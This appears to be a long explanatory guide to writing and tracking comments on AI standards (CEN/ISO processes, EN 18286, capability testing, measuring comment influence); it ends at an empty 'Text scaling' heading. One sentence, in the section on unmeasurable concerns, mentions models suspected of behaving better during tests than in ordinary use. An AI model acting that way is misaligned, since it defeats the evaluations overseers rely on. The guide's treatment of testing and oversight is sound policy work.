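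Since then, the US institute has become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026) describes agreements with frontier laboratories that let the centre examine models before and after deployment. But testing remains voluntary, and Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, argues that the centre's $15 million budget is too small for systematic assessment. NIST has also dropped the word "safety" from the name of the consortium attached to the former institute and shifted the consortium's focus towards innovation and adoption.

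The British body, now called the AI Security Institute, published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* in October 2026. The paper commits the institute to working with developers on practices that "could later inform formal technical standards", and states that the institute is not seeking to impose requirements. This is more engagement with standards than Fort found in 2024, but it falls well short of the common safety thresholds that Fort hoped like-minded institutes would set.

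Singapore took its proposal for a standard on testing generative AI directly to SC 42, whereas Fort had expected testing standards to start in a small group of allies and move there later. SC 42 discussed the proposal, which came from two Singaporean government agencies, in April 2026 at a meeting of more than 250 experts, according to SmartCitiesWorld's *Singapore puts forward standard for testing GenAI systems*. Indiplomacy (2026) identifies the draft as ISO/IEC 42119-8, which covers benchmarking and red teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour.

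For now, institutes seem more useful for providing tests and expert advice than for setting standards. A safety group that has developed a good test could ask an institute to try it on unreleased models, which the group probably could not access itself. A standards committee would then have evidence from someone other than the test's developer.

### The case for leaving the newest problems to others

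Roberts and Ziosi reached a more cautious conclusion in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* (June 2025). They interviewed 50 experts about standards for fairness in the large language models behind chatbots. They deliberately included people who wrote standards in traditional bodies, people who worked for competing organisations such as business consortia, and people who used standards in government or industry. The interviewers asked whether existing AI standards suited advanced systems and who should fill the gaps.

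Interviewees generally thought that international standards could help, and that the bodies behind them had a good reputation. They also described four problems.

Few companies use international AI standards, although some have begun to adopt ISO/IEC 42001. Consortia and government institutes publish competing guidance, and participants felt overwhelmed by the choice. Certification might encourage adoption, but a model's certificate could soon lose its value because the model keeps changing.

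Standards bodies expect members to settle disagreements on technical grounds, but fairness depends on context and national law. One interviewee said that deploying a system that followed the US four-fifths rule would be illegal in the UK. Others thought standards could still offer more general guidance.

SC 42 had 45 participating countries and 25 observers, but civil society, small firms and the Global South had too little say. One person estimated that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to become comfortable with the process. Another said that large technology companies pay experts to spend 80 hours a week on standards, while civil society representatives struggle to find five. OpenAI and several other developers of advanced AI were largely absent.

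An ISO standard takes 18, 24 or 36 months. Faster procedures exist, but they involve less scrutiny, which makes it easier for companies to shape the standard in their own interests. Attempts to include more people have also slowed the work, because new members reopened questions that the others had nearly settled.

Roberts and Ziosi considered three responses, including replacing the traditional standards bodies with new organisations and making the traditional bodies work faster. New organisations did replace them for internet standards, but internet companies needed common standards for their products to work at all. AI companies have no such need, so they have less reason to agree on strong safety rules without outside pressure. Speeding up the traditional bodies would somewhat weaken the careful consensus that gives their standards authority.

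They preferred that standards bodies write general rules and management procedures for well-established, "trailing-edge" problems, while consortia and government institutes write detailed specifications for new, "leading-edge" ones. For example, a standard might require a developer to test its model and refer to an outside organisation's benchmark for the details.

#### How far the study applies to severe risks

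The interviews give a better account of how committees work than public records could, but Roberts and Ziosi do not report how many people held each view. They warn that people who write standards have an interest in writing more of them, and partly for this reason Roberts and Ziosi also interviewed users. An ISO grant funded the research, although the advice to leave the newest issues to others does little to favour ISO.

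Fairness is also an imperfect guide to catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk should cause less disagreement over values, since countries disagree about what counts as fair but few people want a chatbot to help build a biological weapon. Measurement may well be harder. Researchers can publish a test for biased job recommendations, but publishing a detailed test of weapons knowledge could help people trying to build weapons, so a committee might have to rely on results that most members cannot check.

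#### Signs of a division of labour

The benchmark group MLCommons already works with SC 42 in much the way Roberts and Ziosi recommend. Two standards on AI testing, ISO/IEC 42119-2 and 42119-3, cite its benchmarks as examples of standardised methods. MLCommons is also helping to write ISO/IEC 42119-8 and guidance on applying ISO/IEC 42001. It invites people to contribute through its working groups, which can be an easier route for a researcher with a test to offer but no national committee to join.

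A standard that cites a benchmark as an example does not oblige anyone to use it, and MLCommons has an incentive to overstate its influence. Still, citing the benchmark this way lets MLCommons revise a test without waiting for SC 42 to revise the standard. The risk is that an organisation with weaker participation rules than SC 42 would then decide the details.

INCITS 594 may still fit Roberts and Ziosi's division, even though a traditional standards developer has taken on one of the newest problems. The developer is writing a general framework and could leave the individual tests to others. In that case, the standard would cover management duties for severe risk, and the test methods would sit outside it.

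On 15 September 2026, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that the planned body is modelled on FINRA, the industry organisation that oversees US brokers. Six days later, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for compatible national and international frontier standards and for common ways to measure systems and report incidents.

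Such a body would bring in companies that used to stay away from standards work, and it could probably act faster than ISO. But it could also let those companies choose a friendlier forum, which is the danger Roberts and Ziosi see in having many competing organisations. Safety advocates should find out early whether outsiders will have seats or votes.

### Whether an early standard would fix weak practice in place

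Companies already supply much of the material for frontier standards. In September 2025, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025) offered NIST's Zero Drafts project its members' expertise and the consensus they had reached in the Forum's technical reports. According to ANSI's *Summit Tech Conference Agenda 2026* (2026), the INCITS framework draws on risk management processes that leading developers have published. The agenda's panel on the framework had a moderator from the Forum and speakers from NIST, Microsoft and the University of California, Berkeley.

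This is a sensible way to find out what developers can do, but it may define good practice as whatever they do now. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, MIRI, a research institute that focuses on catastrophic risk, examined frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI and judged that they fell short of what mature fields expect of a risk assessment. Those versions date from 2023 to early 2025, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that the frameworks still did not fully match international risk management standards, and that no standardised external audits existed.

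A weak standard could make improvement harder, because a company could point to its certificate when critics asked for more, and a lawmaker could assume that experts had settled the matter. Waiting to standardise also preserves a variety of frameworks. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* notes that differences between frameworks hinder standardisation but may reveal which approaches work best.

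Supporters of early standards reply that without them, companies will set the rules. ARI, a US advocacy group, says in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that each of the three leading developers has weakened or worked around its own safety commitments in the past two years, and that no external standard prevented this. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* that new laws increasingly use companies' own safety frameworks to hold developers to account. Illinois will require independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, but without an agreed standard, auditors will have little to assess a company against except its own commitments.

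The reply is strong on what happens without standards but less detailed on what a voluntary standard would change. A company that abandons its own commitments can abandon a voluntary standard too, unless a law, customer or insurer requires it to comply. ARI itself wants enforceable federal rules.

The danger of entrenching weak practice in a standard depends on the legal setting. In the EU, the presumption of conformity could protect a provider that passes a weak test. But no harmonised standard covers general-purpose models yet, so Europe has time to learn from the EU's code of practice. INCITS 594 will bring no comparable legal benefit under SB 53, so an imperfect first version would do less harm.

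A standard that names one set of test questions will soon be out of date, and developers may train their models to do well on those questions. Requiring developers to justify their choice of test and publish its known weaknesses will make the standard last longer and allow better methods to replace worse ones. Fort notes that committees don't have to wait for ISO's usual five-year review, so they can also plan an early revision.

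### Deciding whether a practice is ready

Often only part of a safety practice is ready for a formal standard. The table applies six questions to dangerous-capability testing. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* describes this testing as finding out whether a model could increase risks to public safety and security, for example by helping someone develop a biological weapon.

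| Question | Evidence so far | Ready for a standard? |
|---|---|---|
| Do people agree on the purpose? | Companies and government institutes look for similar dangers, including weapons and cyberattacks | Yes |
| Has anyone besides the inventor used it? | Both developers and government institutes test frontier models | Yes |
| Do separate teams get the same result? | Prompts and tools can change a score | Not for pass marks |
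| Does the result predict real harm? | A high score on questions does not prove that a model can help a beginner | Not yet |
| Can an outsider check the work? | Some institutes have access, but it is voluntary and much of the material is sensitive | Partly |
| Will the wording outlast current models? | General duties probably will; individual question sets probably won't | For general duties |

A committee could therefore require a developer to test its model before release and after any major change. The developer would have to set its threshold before seeing the results, and record which version it tested and which tools and how many attempts the model had. It would also have to state which dangers the tests could not rule out. In the example of the two laboratories, this record would at least explain why one measured 48% and the other 71%.

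The committee should leave the question sets and pass marks to a separate specification that a consortium or institute can update. Before moving a pass mark into the standard, it should ask for similar results from at least two independent teams testing the same models, and for some evidence that the score reflects what people can do with the model's help. Righetti suggests a randomised trial in which some non-experts attempt a task with AI and others without it. For dangerous tasks, researchers would need a harmless substitute that uses similar skills.

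Incident reporting is further along in some respects, because a committee can agree on a form and a set of definitions without knowing how to measure danger. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, a set of slides from a May 2026 workshop, distinguishes between formally reporting to an authority, routinely sharing safety information, and containing an incident. The slides warn against deadlines too short for proper analysis and against assuming that a duty to report gives anyone the ability to respond.

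California allows 15 days for most reports of a critical safety incident, while New York's RAISE Act will, from January 2027, allow 72 hours. A standard cannot change either deadline, but it could define a short first report for the New York deadline and a fuller one for later, so that a developer describes the same incident in the same terms to both states.

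## How to write a comment and follow it to a decision

A committee has to answer every comment it receives on a draft, and there may be more than a thousand. For each one, it needs to know which words the commenter wants to change, why, and what should replace them. CEN and CENELEC collect this information on a standard form, and ISO and IEC use nearly the same one.

### The comment form

CEN requires national bodies to use its Commenting Form when they respond to a public enquiry. Each row holds one comment.

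| Field | What goes in it | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Source | A country code or the name of an organisation | It shows who supports the comment |
| Clause | The clause number, with the paragraph, table or line | Experts can discuss all the comments on a passage together |
| Type | General, technical or editorial | It tells the committee how much the change would affect |
| Comment | The problem and the reason to fix it | It has to persuade people who do not share the commenter's worries |
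| Proposed change | The exact words to add, delete or replace | The editor can copy them into the draft |
| Observations of the secretariat | The committee's decision; the commenter leaves it blank | It records what the committee did with the comment |

A general comment concerns the whole document, such as an objection that it overlooks children. A technical comment would change what someone following the standard has to do, measure or record. An editorial comment corrects grammar, numbering or an unclear phrase without changing the meaning. A proposal to replace "should" with "shall" is therefore a technical comment, even though it changes one word.

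A comment's type can decide whether the change it proposes gets into the published text. Under CEN's ordinary rules, if a committee publishes a draft straight after the enquiry, staff can still make editorial corrections but not technical changes.

### A weak and a strong version of the same comment

The October 2025 draft of EN 18286, the quality management standard, gives a provider several ways to show that its system meets the AI Act's requirements. The provider can use harmonised standards cited in the Official Journal, technical rules adopted by the Commission, other standards, or "other technical specifications or solutions". CEN illustrates the last option with a company that makes AI fall detectors and relies on a method it developed itself.

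Suppose a safety group worries that such a company will test its detector only on easy cases. Both versions of the comment below are invented examples.

| Field | Weak version (constructed) | Strong version (constructed) |
|---|---|---|
| Clause | Whole document | 4.4.3.1 d) |
| Type | General | Technical |
| Comment | The draft lets companies mark their own homework. It should take safety much more seriously. | The list does not specify what evidence a provider needs if it relies on its own solution. A company could test a fall detector only on sudden falls. The detector might then miss someone who slides slowly from a chair, and that person could lie injured for hours. Article 17(1)(d) and (e) of the AI Act cover test procedures and the means of compliance where a provider does not fully apply harmonised standards. |
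| Proposed change | Make sure that properly qualified people check these systems. | Add after d): "A provider that selects d) shall document, for each essential requirement concerned, the test procedure, the conditions of use tested, the acceptance criterion set before testing, and the result for each condition. The record shall be detailed enough for another person to repeat the test." |

The weak version raises a reasonable concern but leaves the editor to work out which clauses to change and how. An editor who disagreed could reply that the whole standard is about safety.

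Naming the clause directs the comment to the experts discussing that passage. Changing the comment type to technical shows that the group wants a new duty. The new justification describes a particular failure, who it would hurt and which part of the law covers it, so even a reader who trusts companies can agree that the list has a gap.

The proposed wording is ready to use. Setting the criterion before testing stops the company from choosing a pass mark to fit its results, and reporting each condition separately stops a good average from hiding poor performance on slow falls. The strong version also drops the requirement for qualified people, because a qualified person can still run a bad test.

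The company would still choose its own pass mark. A standard that applies to every sector can't sensibly set a detection rate for fall detectors, although a standard for those devices could. The committee might also reply that clause 8.4, on verification and validation, already deals with testing. The group should read that clause first, and propose the addition there if it fits better.

### Wording that can pass the Commission's checklist

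A harmonised standard also has to satisfy the European Commission, which uses a checklist originally developed for outside consultants. Committees are supposed to assess their own drafts against a common version of this checklist, according to ETSI's *Checklist for standards in response to a standardization request*. For the AI Act, the Commission's own staff do the assessment, and ETUC reported in December 2025 that they would assess every requested standard before public enquiry.

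The table applies four of the criteria to an imaginary standard for fall detectors. The wording and numbers are invented.

| Criterion | Wording likely to fail | Wording more likely to pass |
|---|---|---|
| Clear requirements | The detector shall be sufficiently reliable. | The detector shall raise an alarm within 30 seconds in at least 95 of the 100 test falls. |
| Reproducible tests | Experts shall confirm that the detector works. | The tester shall run each of the 100 falls described in Annex A once, with the sensor on the left wrist. |
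| Rules about the product | The provider shall employ experienced engineers. | The detector shall warn the wearer when its battery falls below 10%. |
| No reinterpretation of the law | A detector that passes this test poses an acceptable risk under the AI Act. | The provider shall record the test result in the risk management file. |

The first criterion rules out a common approach in international standards. In *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, Adam Leon Smith explains that a harmonised standard can't let the provider make arbitrary choices, such as selecting measures from a list like the one in ISO/IEC 42001. A commenter who proposes a list of safety practices to choose from may therefore fail to change the standard, even if every practice is sound.

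The third criterion is less of an obstacle in EN 18286, whose October draft has clauses on resources and competence.

A commenter may also want a standard to require more than the law does. According to ETSI's guidance on citation, a standard gives no presumption of conformity with requirements that are not in the legislation, and must not imply that it does. Linking a proposal to an article of the Act, as the strong comment does, avoids this problem.

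Committee members have a practical reason to reject wording that fails the checklist, even if they share the concern behind it. A negative assessment may keep the standard out of the Official Journal, and CEN accepts that risk as a reason for a national body to vote against the final draft.

### Concerns that nobody can measure yet

The checklist favours harms that people already know how to measure. Suppose relatives visit less often because they trust the fall detector, and the wearer's health declines without anyone noticing. A laboratory test that drops a dummy on a mat can't detect this harm. Researchers who suspect that a model behaves better during tests than in ordinary use have a similar problem, because a standard test might not reveal the behaviour.

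Strict criteria may therefore lead a committee to regulate minor, measurable faults and leave out more serious ones. But a vague requirement could protect the wearer less than having no clause. If a standard required providers to "minimise over-reliance", each would decide what that meant, and one that interpreted it leniently could still claim the presumption of conformity.

A requirement can be checkable without containing a number. The October draft of EN 18286 allows evidence for verification to come from document review. The safety group could ask that providers record every report of a missed fall or an unnoticed decline in health, and review their instructions after a stated number of reports. This requirement would fit in the clause on monitoring after a product reaches the market. An auditor could check that the provider kept the record and carried out the reviews, but would find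 it harder to judge the quality of the reviews.

If even that is too difficult, the group can propose guidance in an informative annex or a separate technical report. JTC 21's working group on operational aspects set aside contributions on a catalogue of AI risks to finish the risk management standard sooner, and ETUC reported that the working group would return to them in 2026. The July 2026 list from Portail Qualité includes a planned technical report with a checklist of AI risks, which is probably the same project. Such a report can help people develop methods for a later standard, but providers do not have to follow it.

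### From the comment to a decision

During a public enquiry, anyone in a country whose standards body belongs to CEN or CENELEC can comment without joining that body. The national body may set an earlier deadline than the European one. The national body's mirror committee then decides which comments to adopt as the country's own. Liaison organisations can comment directly. Adam Leon Smith counted 17 organisations with partner or liaison status in JTC 21. Three of the Annex III organisations, ANEC, ECOS and ETUC, can also submit a formal opinion to the secretariat of CEN and CENELEC's technical boards.

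JTC 21 then handles the comments in roughly this order:

1. One working day after the enquiry closes, CEN's central office compiles the votes and comments and sends them to the national bodies, partner organisations and the Commission.
2. The project editor, who is responsible for the text, proposes a decision on each comment.
3. Experts who disagree with a proposed decision ask the working group to reconsider it.
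4. The working group discusses these requests at a meeting.
5. The committee secretary sends the table of decisions and the revised draft to the full committee, which decides what to do next.

CEN requires a decision on every comment, including those from countries that voted for the draft. A committee that rejects a comment should also give its reason, according to *European comments resolution meeting*, a guide from KAN, a German organisation that works on occupational safety in standards.

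A commenter can use a reconsideration request to challenge the editor's proposed decision, which will probably stand if nobody objects. The working group took requests on the accuracy and robustness draft until 27 January 2026 and began reviewing them the next day. The editor of the standard on AI ethicists published proposed decisions on 13 January, and experts had until 10 February to object. Commenters submitted more than 400 requests on the risk management draft before it reached the enquiry.

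A useful request addresses the editor's reason instead of repeating the original comment. If the editor rejected the fall-detector comment because clause 8.4 already covered testing, the group should identify what that clause leaves out, such as separate results for each condition of use.

### How prEN 18286 became EN 18286

Draft European standards have "prEN" before their number, and finished ones have "EN". The quality management standard took about 20 months to go from approved project to approved text.

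| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | The project received approval |
| June 2025 | JTC 21 held an internal ballot on an early draft |
| 14 October 2025 | The working group agreed unanimously on the text for enquiry |
| 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026 | National bodies, liaison organisations and the public could comment |
| 2–6 March 2026 | The working group met in London to discuss requests for reconsideration |
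| 11 June 2026 | The formal vote closed, and the standard passed |
| 12 July 2026 | CEN and CENELEC adopted it |
| 14 October 2026 | The standard entered into force, according to Digital Policy Alert |

#### The failed enquiry

To pass, a draft needs the support of at least 55% of the national bodies voting, and those in favour must represent at least 65% of the population of the countries voting. Abstentions do not count. A draft can therefore have the support of most national bodies and still fail if several populous countries oppose it.

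For standards that the Commission has requested, CEN's *Voting policy* provides for a second count that includes only "Blue-type" members, broadly the national bodies from the EU and the European Economic Area. If the two counts disagree, the second normally prevails after further discussion. This matters when safety advocates choose which national bodies to brief. The British body, for example, can help draft a requested standard and vote on it, but its vote is not included in the second count.

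ETUC reported that the draft of EN 18286 failed both tests and drew 1,288 comments. The working group had been unanimous three months earlier, but this did not predict the national votes. National bodies have to justify a vote against a draft, but their reasons in this case are not on the public record.

The editor then proposed a decision on every comment. If the London meeting had discussed them all in five eight-hour days, each would have received less than two minutes. The experts concentrated on requests to reconsider the proposed decisions, so they could spend longer on disputed comments. However, commenters who had no one to make a request for them were unlikely to have their comments discussed.

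#### The final vote and what changed

CEN's record of the formal vote gives the closing date but no tally. The vote closed 14 weeks after the London meeting, too soon for a second 12-week public enquiry followed by a formal vote, so the public apparently had no second chance to comment on this standard. The national bodies could still reject the revised text. KAN's *European working group incorporates the comments* recommends a new enquiry if comments lead to significant changes.

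National timetables added to the difficulty. DIN invited comments on the German edition of the old draft until 20 April, more than six weeks after the London meeting. Those comments might have informed the German position on the final vote, but they came too late for the experts in London.

Readers can learn little from the public record about what changed on safety. The published scope describes the standard as "primarily intended" for organisations that provide high-risk AI systems, whereas the scope of the October draft did not mention high-risk systems. The published scope also mentions defining, implementing and maintaining a quality management system, but no longer mentions improving one. Neither change shows that the requirements became weaker, since a scope only summarises them. To find out how the safety requirements changed, a reader would need to buy the final standard and compare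 it with the draft clause by clause.

### The decision to skip the formal vote

Under CEN's ordinary rules, a committee can skip the formal vote if the enquiry succeeded and the committee accepted no technical changes. If it accepts a technical change, the national bodies vote again on the revised text.

The October 2025 measures relaxed this rule for key AI standards, so a positive enquiry is enough. JTC 21 then deals with the comments in the next version, which CEN-CENELEC promised to start preparing immediately after publication. CEN-CENELEC called this an "exceptional and temporary measure" to meet urgent demand.

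Commenters lose the chance to improve the first edition. Suppose 70% of national bodies, representing 75% of the population, approve a draft on robustness, but one of them points out a dangerous gap in a test. Normally the committee could close the gap and hold a second vote. Under the October decision, it can publish the standard with the gap. If the Commission cites that edition, providers who use the faulty test gain the presumption of conformity until a better edition replaces it.

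CEN-CENELEC's case for speed was strongest in October 2025, when the AI Act's main high-risk duties were due to apply the following August and none of the requested standards was finished. The enquiry remained open to everyone, and a late standard would have left providers to interpret the law on their own. The EU has since postponed those duties to December 2027 at the earliest. Companies still need time to prepare, but the delay makes it harder to justify publishing a standard with a known safety gap.

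#### Why the first vote matters more

CEN's *Enquiry/Formal Vote*, a guide for national bodies, advises them to vote yes at the enquiry only if they could accept the draft without the changes requested in their technical comments. An advocate who considers a change essential should therefore try to persuade the national body to vote no and give the missing change as its reason. Some of the votes against the draft of EN 18286 may have come from bodies that wanted changes and knew that a positive result could postpone those changes.

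The first vote also limits how a national body is expected to act in the formal vote on the final draft. If it voted no, it can vote no again on the grounds that the committee rejected its comments. If it voted yes, it should oppose the final draft only if the text has changed substantially or received a negative assessment. Any technical comment it sends with the formal vote has to wait for the next revision.

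Voting no delays the whole standard, including its good parts. A no vote makes sense when a gap could get people hurt, but a minor improvement can wait for the next edition.

### Why comments fail

| Failure | How it shows | How to avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| No proposed text | The committee notes the concern but changes nothing | Write the sentence that should appear in the standard |
| Wrong clause | The reply refers to another clause or calls the comment out of scope | Read the scope and the list of contents first |
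| No national body in support | The comment is missing from the compiled list, or only one organisation supports it | Brief several mirror committees before their deadlines |
| Nobody at the resolution meeting | A rejection stands even though its reason is easy to answer | Find an expert who will attend and can request reconsideration |
| An essential change sent with a yes vote | The standard appears without the change | Ask the national body to vote no and explain why |

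People can easily choose the wrong clause when a draft mentions their concern in several places. In the October draft of EN 18286, a note to the definition of verification lists consultation with affected people as a possible check on risks to rights. Someone who wanted to make consultation compulsory might ask the committee to change "can" to "shall" in that note. But definitions explain terms rather than impose duties, so the editor could reject the comment without considering its merits. The clause on verification and validation would be a better place for the comment.

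A lack of support from the national body is harder to spot because the commenter may hear nothing. Mirror committees discuss comments before sending them on, and a committee dominated by industry may decide not to forward a request for stricter testing. The commenter should ask the national body whether it sent the comment and whether it changed the wording. The commenter can also submit the same point through a liaison organisation.

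To prepare for the internal ballots in June 2025, ETUC's AI standardisation task force met on 13 June to review two drafts, then sent the working group a consolidated set of comments, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Shaping European Standards Supporting the AI Act*. ETUC also takes part in several of JTC 21's working groups, so it could have someone present when the experts discussed its comments. A small safety group could get some of the same benefits by agreeing on wording with an organisation that already attends.

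### Appeals and formal objections

A commenter who loses usually needs a national body to bring an appeal. Under the ISO and IEC rules, a national body can appeal if it believes a committee broke procedure or acted against public interests such as safety, health or the environment. The appeal goes to the level above the committee. CEN and CENELEC have a similar procedure involving their technical boards. An appeal is probably easiest to win if documents can prove the fault, for example if the committee never decided on a comment.

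The European Commission explains that only a member state or the European Parliament can bring a formal objection against a cited standard, and that the objection has to show that the standard does not entirely satisfy the legal requirements it aims to cover.

A sensible comment that the committee rejected can support an objection, although the rejection alone is not a reason for one. The completed form shows that the committee knew about a gap and why it left it. Confidentiality rules may prevent a safety group from publishing that form, but the group can keep a copy of its own comment and tell its government which clause falls short of which article. The government can then ask the national standards body for the committee's answer.

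## How to measure whether a comment changed the text

A completed comment form records what the committee decided about each comment. To measure influence, an evaluator also needs to know what the committee would have written without the comment, and no document records that. Researchers who study lobbying have faced the same problem for decades. They have mostly studied EU laws and US regulations, but the authorities that write those also publish drafts, collect comments and make revisions, so many of the methods can be used for standards.

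### Why influence is hard to measure

Researchers call the text that would have existed without the comment the counterfactual. Influence is the difference between the two:

influence = final text − counterfactual text

Suppose a safety group comments that a standard on fall detectors should require separate test results for each condition of use, and the final text includes that requirement. The comment changed the text only if the committee would otherwise have left the requirement out. The editor may already have planned to include it, or a Commission official may have asked for it.

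Several groups often ask for the same thing. If a consumer body and a hospital association both sent the same comment, and either could have persuaded the committee alone, the committee would still have added the requirement had only one of them sent it. By the definition above, neither had any influence, even though the requirement exists because of their comments. Here it makes more sense to measure the groups' combined influence than to divide the credit between them.

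Groups also work against each other. Dür (2008) points out in *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU* that a group that fails to change a decision may still have prevented a worse one. A safety group that keeps "shall" in a draft against ten requests for "should" has influenced the standard, even though the draft and the final text are identical.

Some influence on a text doesn't appear in the comments. In *Who Gets Heeded?*, Fan and Yao (2026) studied comments on US Environmental Protection Agency rules. They warn that their data miss private meetings, lobbying before the agency proposes a rule, and review by the White House budget office. In a standards committee, a company may likewise have supplied the first draft or talked to the editor between meetings.

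People also soften their demands in advance. An advocate who expects a committee to reject independent testing may ask only for a record of the company's own tests. If the committee agrees, the form shows complete success and omits the larger demand. Committees anticipate reactions too. Dür gives the example of EU farm policy, where the Commission probably considers how farm lobbies will react before it proposes a reform. A working group that expects companies to ignore a strict standard might likewise write a mild one before any company comments.

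### The methods and their typical errors

| Method | Data needed | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rates | Every comment and the committee's decision on it | Easy comments make a participant look influential |
| Preference attainment | The draft, the final text and what each participant wanted | Luck counts as influence |
| Text reuse | The comments and both versions of the text | It misses ideas that the committee put in its own words |
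| Text scaling | Many long documents by similar authors | Differences in style look like differences in position |
| Process tracing and interviews | Dated documents and people willing to talk | Missing evidence looks like missing influence |
| Comparison by timing or outside shock | Two sets of comments, only one of which had a real chance to matter | The two sets differ in other ways |

### Acceptance rates

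The evaluator collects the committee's decisions, splits any comment that asks for several changes, and sorts the results by type. For each participant and type, the acceptance rate is accepted comments divided by comments filed. Partly accepted comments need their own category.

An invented example shows why the sorting matters.

| Comments accepted | Safety group | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| Editorial | 22 of 28 (79%) | 30 of 40 (75%) |
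| Technical | 2 of 12 (17%) | 24 of 60 (40%) |
| All | 24 of 40 (60%) | 54 of 100 (54%) |

The safety group has a higher overall acceptance rate than the developer, but the committee accepted 17% of the group's technical comments and 40% of the developer's. The group leads overall because 70% of its comments were editorial, compared with 40% of the developer's, and this committee accepts most editorial comments from anyone. If the developer had filed the same mix of editorial and technical comments as the group and kept its own acceptance rate for each type, the committee would have accepted 64.5% of its comments.

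Twelve technical comments is a small sample, though. If the committee had chosen at random which 26 technical comments to accept, the group would have had two or fewer accepted about one time in nine. An evaluator would need results from several drafts before concluding that the committee treated the group's comments differently from the others.

Even a reliable gap in acceptance rates would not prove favouritism, because the developer may have written clearer comments or asked for less. An accepted comment may also have no lasting effect, because the committee later deletes the whole clause or had already decided to make the change. Acceptance rates are most useful for choosing which comments to examine more closely, which here would be the group's two accepted technical comments.

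### Preference attainment

This method compares what each participant wanted with what it got. The evaluator chooses one issue, defines a scale for it, and places the draft, the final text and each participant's ideal on that scale. The gain is then the reduction in distance:

gain = |ideal − draft| − |ideal − final|

The vertical bars mean that only the size of the distance counts, not its direction. Dür describes how Schneider and Baltz used a difference of this kind to measure influence in a study of 15 EU legislative proposals.

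An invented example scores the strictness of a standard's testing provisions for fall detectors from 0 to 10. A standard with no provision on testing scores 0, and one that requires an independent laboratory and a fixed pass mark scores 10. The draft recommends that the provider test the detector (4). The final text requires a test and a written record (6). The safety group's ideal is for an outside laboratory to repeat the test (9). The developer would accept a compulsory test without a record (5).

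| | Ideal | Distance from draft | Distance from final text | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety group | 9 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Developer | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The safety group gained more, but the final text was still closer to the developer's ideal (1 point away) than to the group's (3 points away), so which side did better depends on whether the measure is gain or distance.

The result can also depend on how an evaluator scores movement. *Measuring Interest Group Influence Using Quantitative Text Analysis* (Klüver, 2009) helped bring computer analysis of position papers into this field. In related work, Klüver uses three scores: whether the text moved in a group's direction, whether the distance between them shrank, and by what proportion. In the example, the developer succeeds on the first score because the text rose from 4 towards 5 and then passed it. The developer fails on the second and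 gets zero on the third, while the safety group gets 40% on the third. Across 15 EU proposals, the three scores correlated at 0.82 or more, so the choice of score matters less in a large study than in an evaluation of a single clause.

#### Why neither result proves influence

Suppose Commission officials had told the working group that a recommendation was too vague, and the experts would have moved the text to 6 even without comments. The safety group then gained 2 points without having any influence. Now suppose the committee would have gone to 8 if the developer had stayed silent. The developer then lowered the text by 2 points, although its measured gain is 0. This method measures what Klüver calls "success", the sum of influence and luck.

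Stated ideals are also unreliable, because a group may exaggerate or soften its demands. If the safety group wanted 7 but asked for 9 as a bargaining position, the final text is only 1 point from its true ideal, as close as it is to the developer's. If the group wanted 9 but asked for only 6, it appears to have got everything it wanted. Its gain is 2 in every case, so gain is the safer measure when stated ideals may be inaccurate, provided the ideal is at least as strict as the final text.

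The scale is also a judgement. Moving from 4 to 6 may be much easier than moving from 7 to 9, and another evaluator might have put the written record at 5. For longer documents, Egerod (2016), in *Poisson Scaling of Interest Group Positions from Text in EU Consultations*, used a counting rule based on earlier research. A coder counts the passages that favour less regulation (D) and those that favour more (R), and calculates:

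position = log((D + 0.5) / (R + 0.5))

With natural logarithms, a paper with one passage supporting less regulation and nine supporting more gets a score of about −1.8, and a paper with eight passages supporting less and four supporting more gets about 0.6. Adding 0.5 to each count allows for papers with no passages on one side. Two coders who follow this rule will probably agree more often than two who choose a number from 0 to 10.

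#### Many participants and many issues

With more participants, an evaluator can compare them two at a time and record whose preferred outcome was closer to the final text. Dür notes that the number of pairs rises steeply, because n participants make n(n − 1)/2 pairs. The 17 organisations with partner or liaison status in JTC 21 would make 136 pairs for every issue. He also warns that this comparison puts participants with extreme positions at a disadvantage, because it measures closeness and ignores how far they moved the result. Many safety groups would face this disadvantage.

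Issues differ in importance too. In another of Dür's examples, a group succeeds on only 20% of issues, but those are the ones it cares about most. Counting all issues equally would make the group look weak.

### Text reuse

Tracing the wording of a comment into the final text takes four steps:

1. Mark the words in the final text that were not in the draft.
2. Search the comments for the same words or a close paraphrase.
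3. Search the AI Act, international standards and other texts that the commenter and the committee could both have copied.
4. Read the draft, the comment and the final text side by side.

*DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) measured on a large scale whether comments changed US federal rules. For each change, a language model compared the proposal, the comment and the final rule, then classified whether the agency had adopted the comment's wording, responded to its substance in other words, only dealt with the same topic, or gone against it. The second category matters because editors often rewrite what they accept.

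An unusual phrase that appears in both a comment and the final standard is good evidence that the committee used the comment's wording. If the final standard on fall detectors requires results "for each condition of use", and that phrase appears in one comment and nowhere else, the committee probably took it from there. A phrase from the AI Act is much weaker evidence, since every member of the committee has read the Act. A match also shows only where the words came from, and the committee might have written an equivalent requirement without the comment.

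Automatic measures of similarity can mislead in another way. Fan and Yao used one to decide whether agencies had merely edited each obligation in a rule or changed its substance. They then judged 150 pairs of obligations themselves, without seeing the program's labels, and agreed with each other on 96% of them. On whether a change was editorial or substantive, the program's agreement with their joint verdict was only 0.137 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The program compared wording, whereas Fan and Yao judged whether a company would have to act differently. Such a program would score a change from "should" to "shall" as trivial.

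### Text scaling

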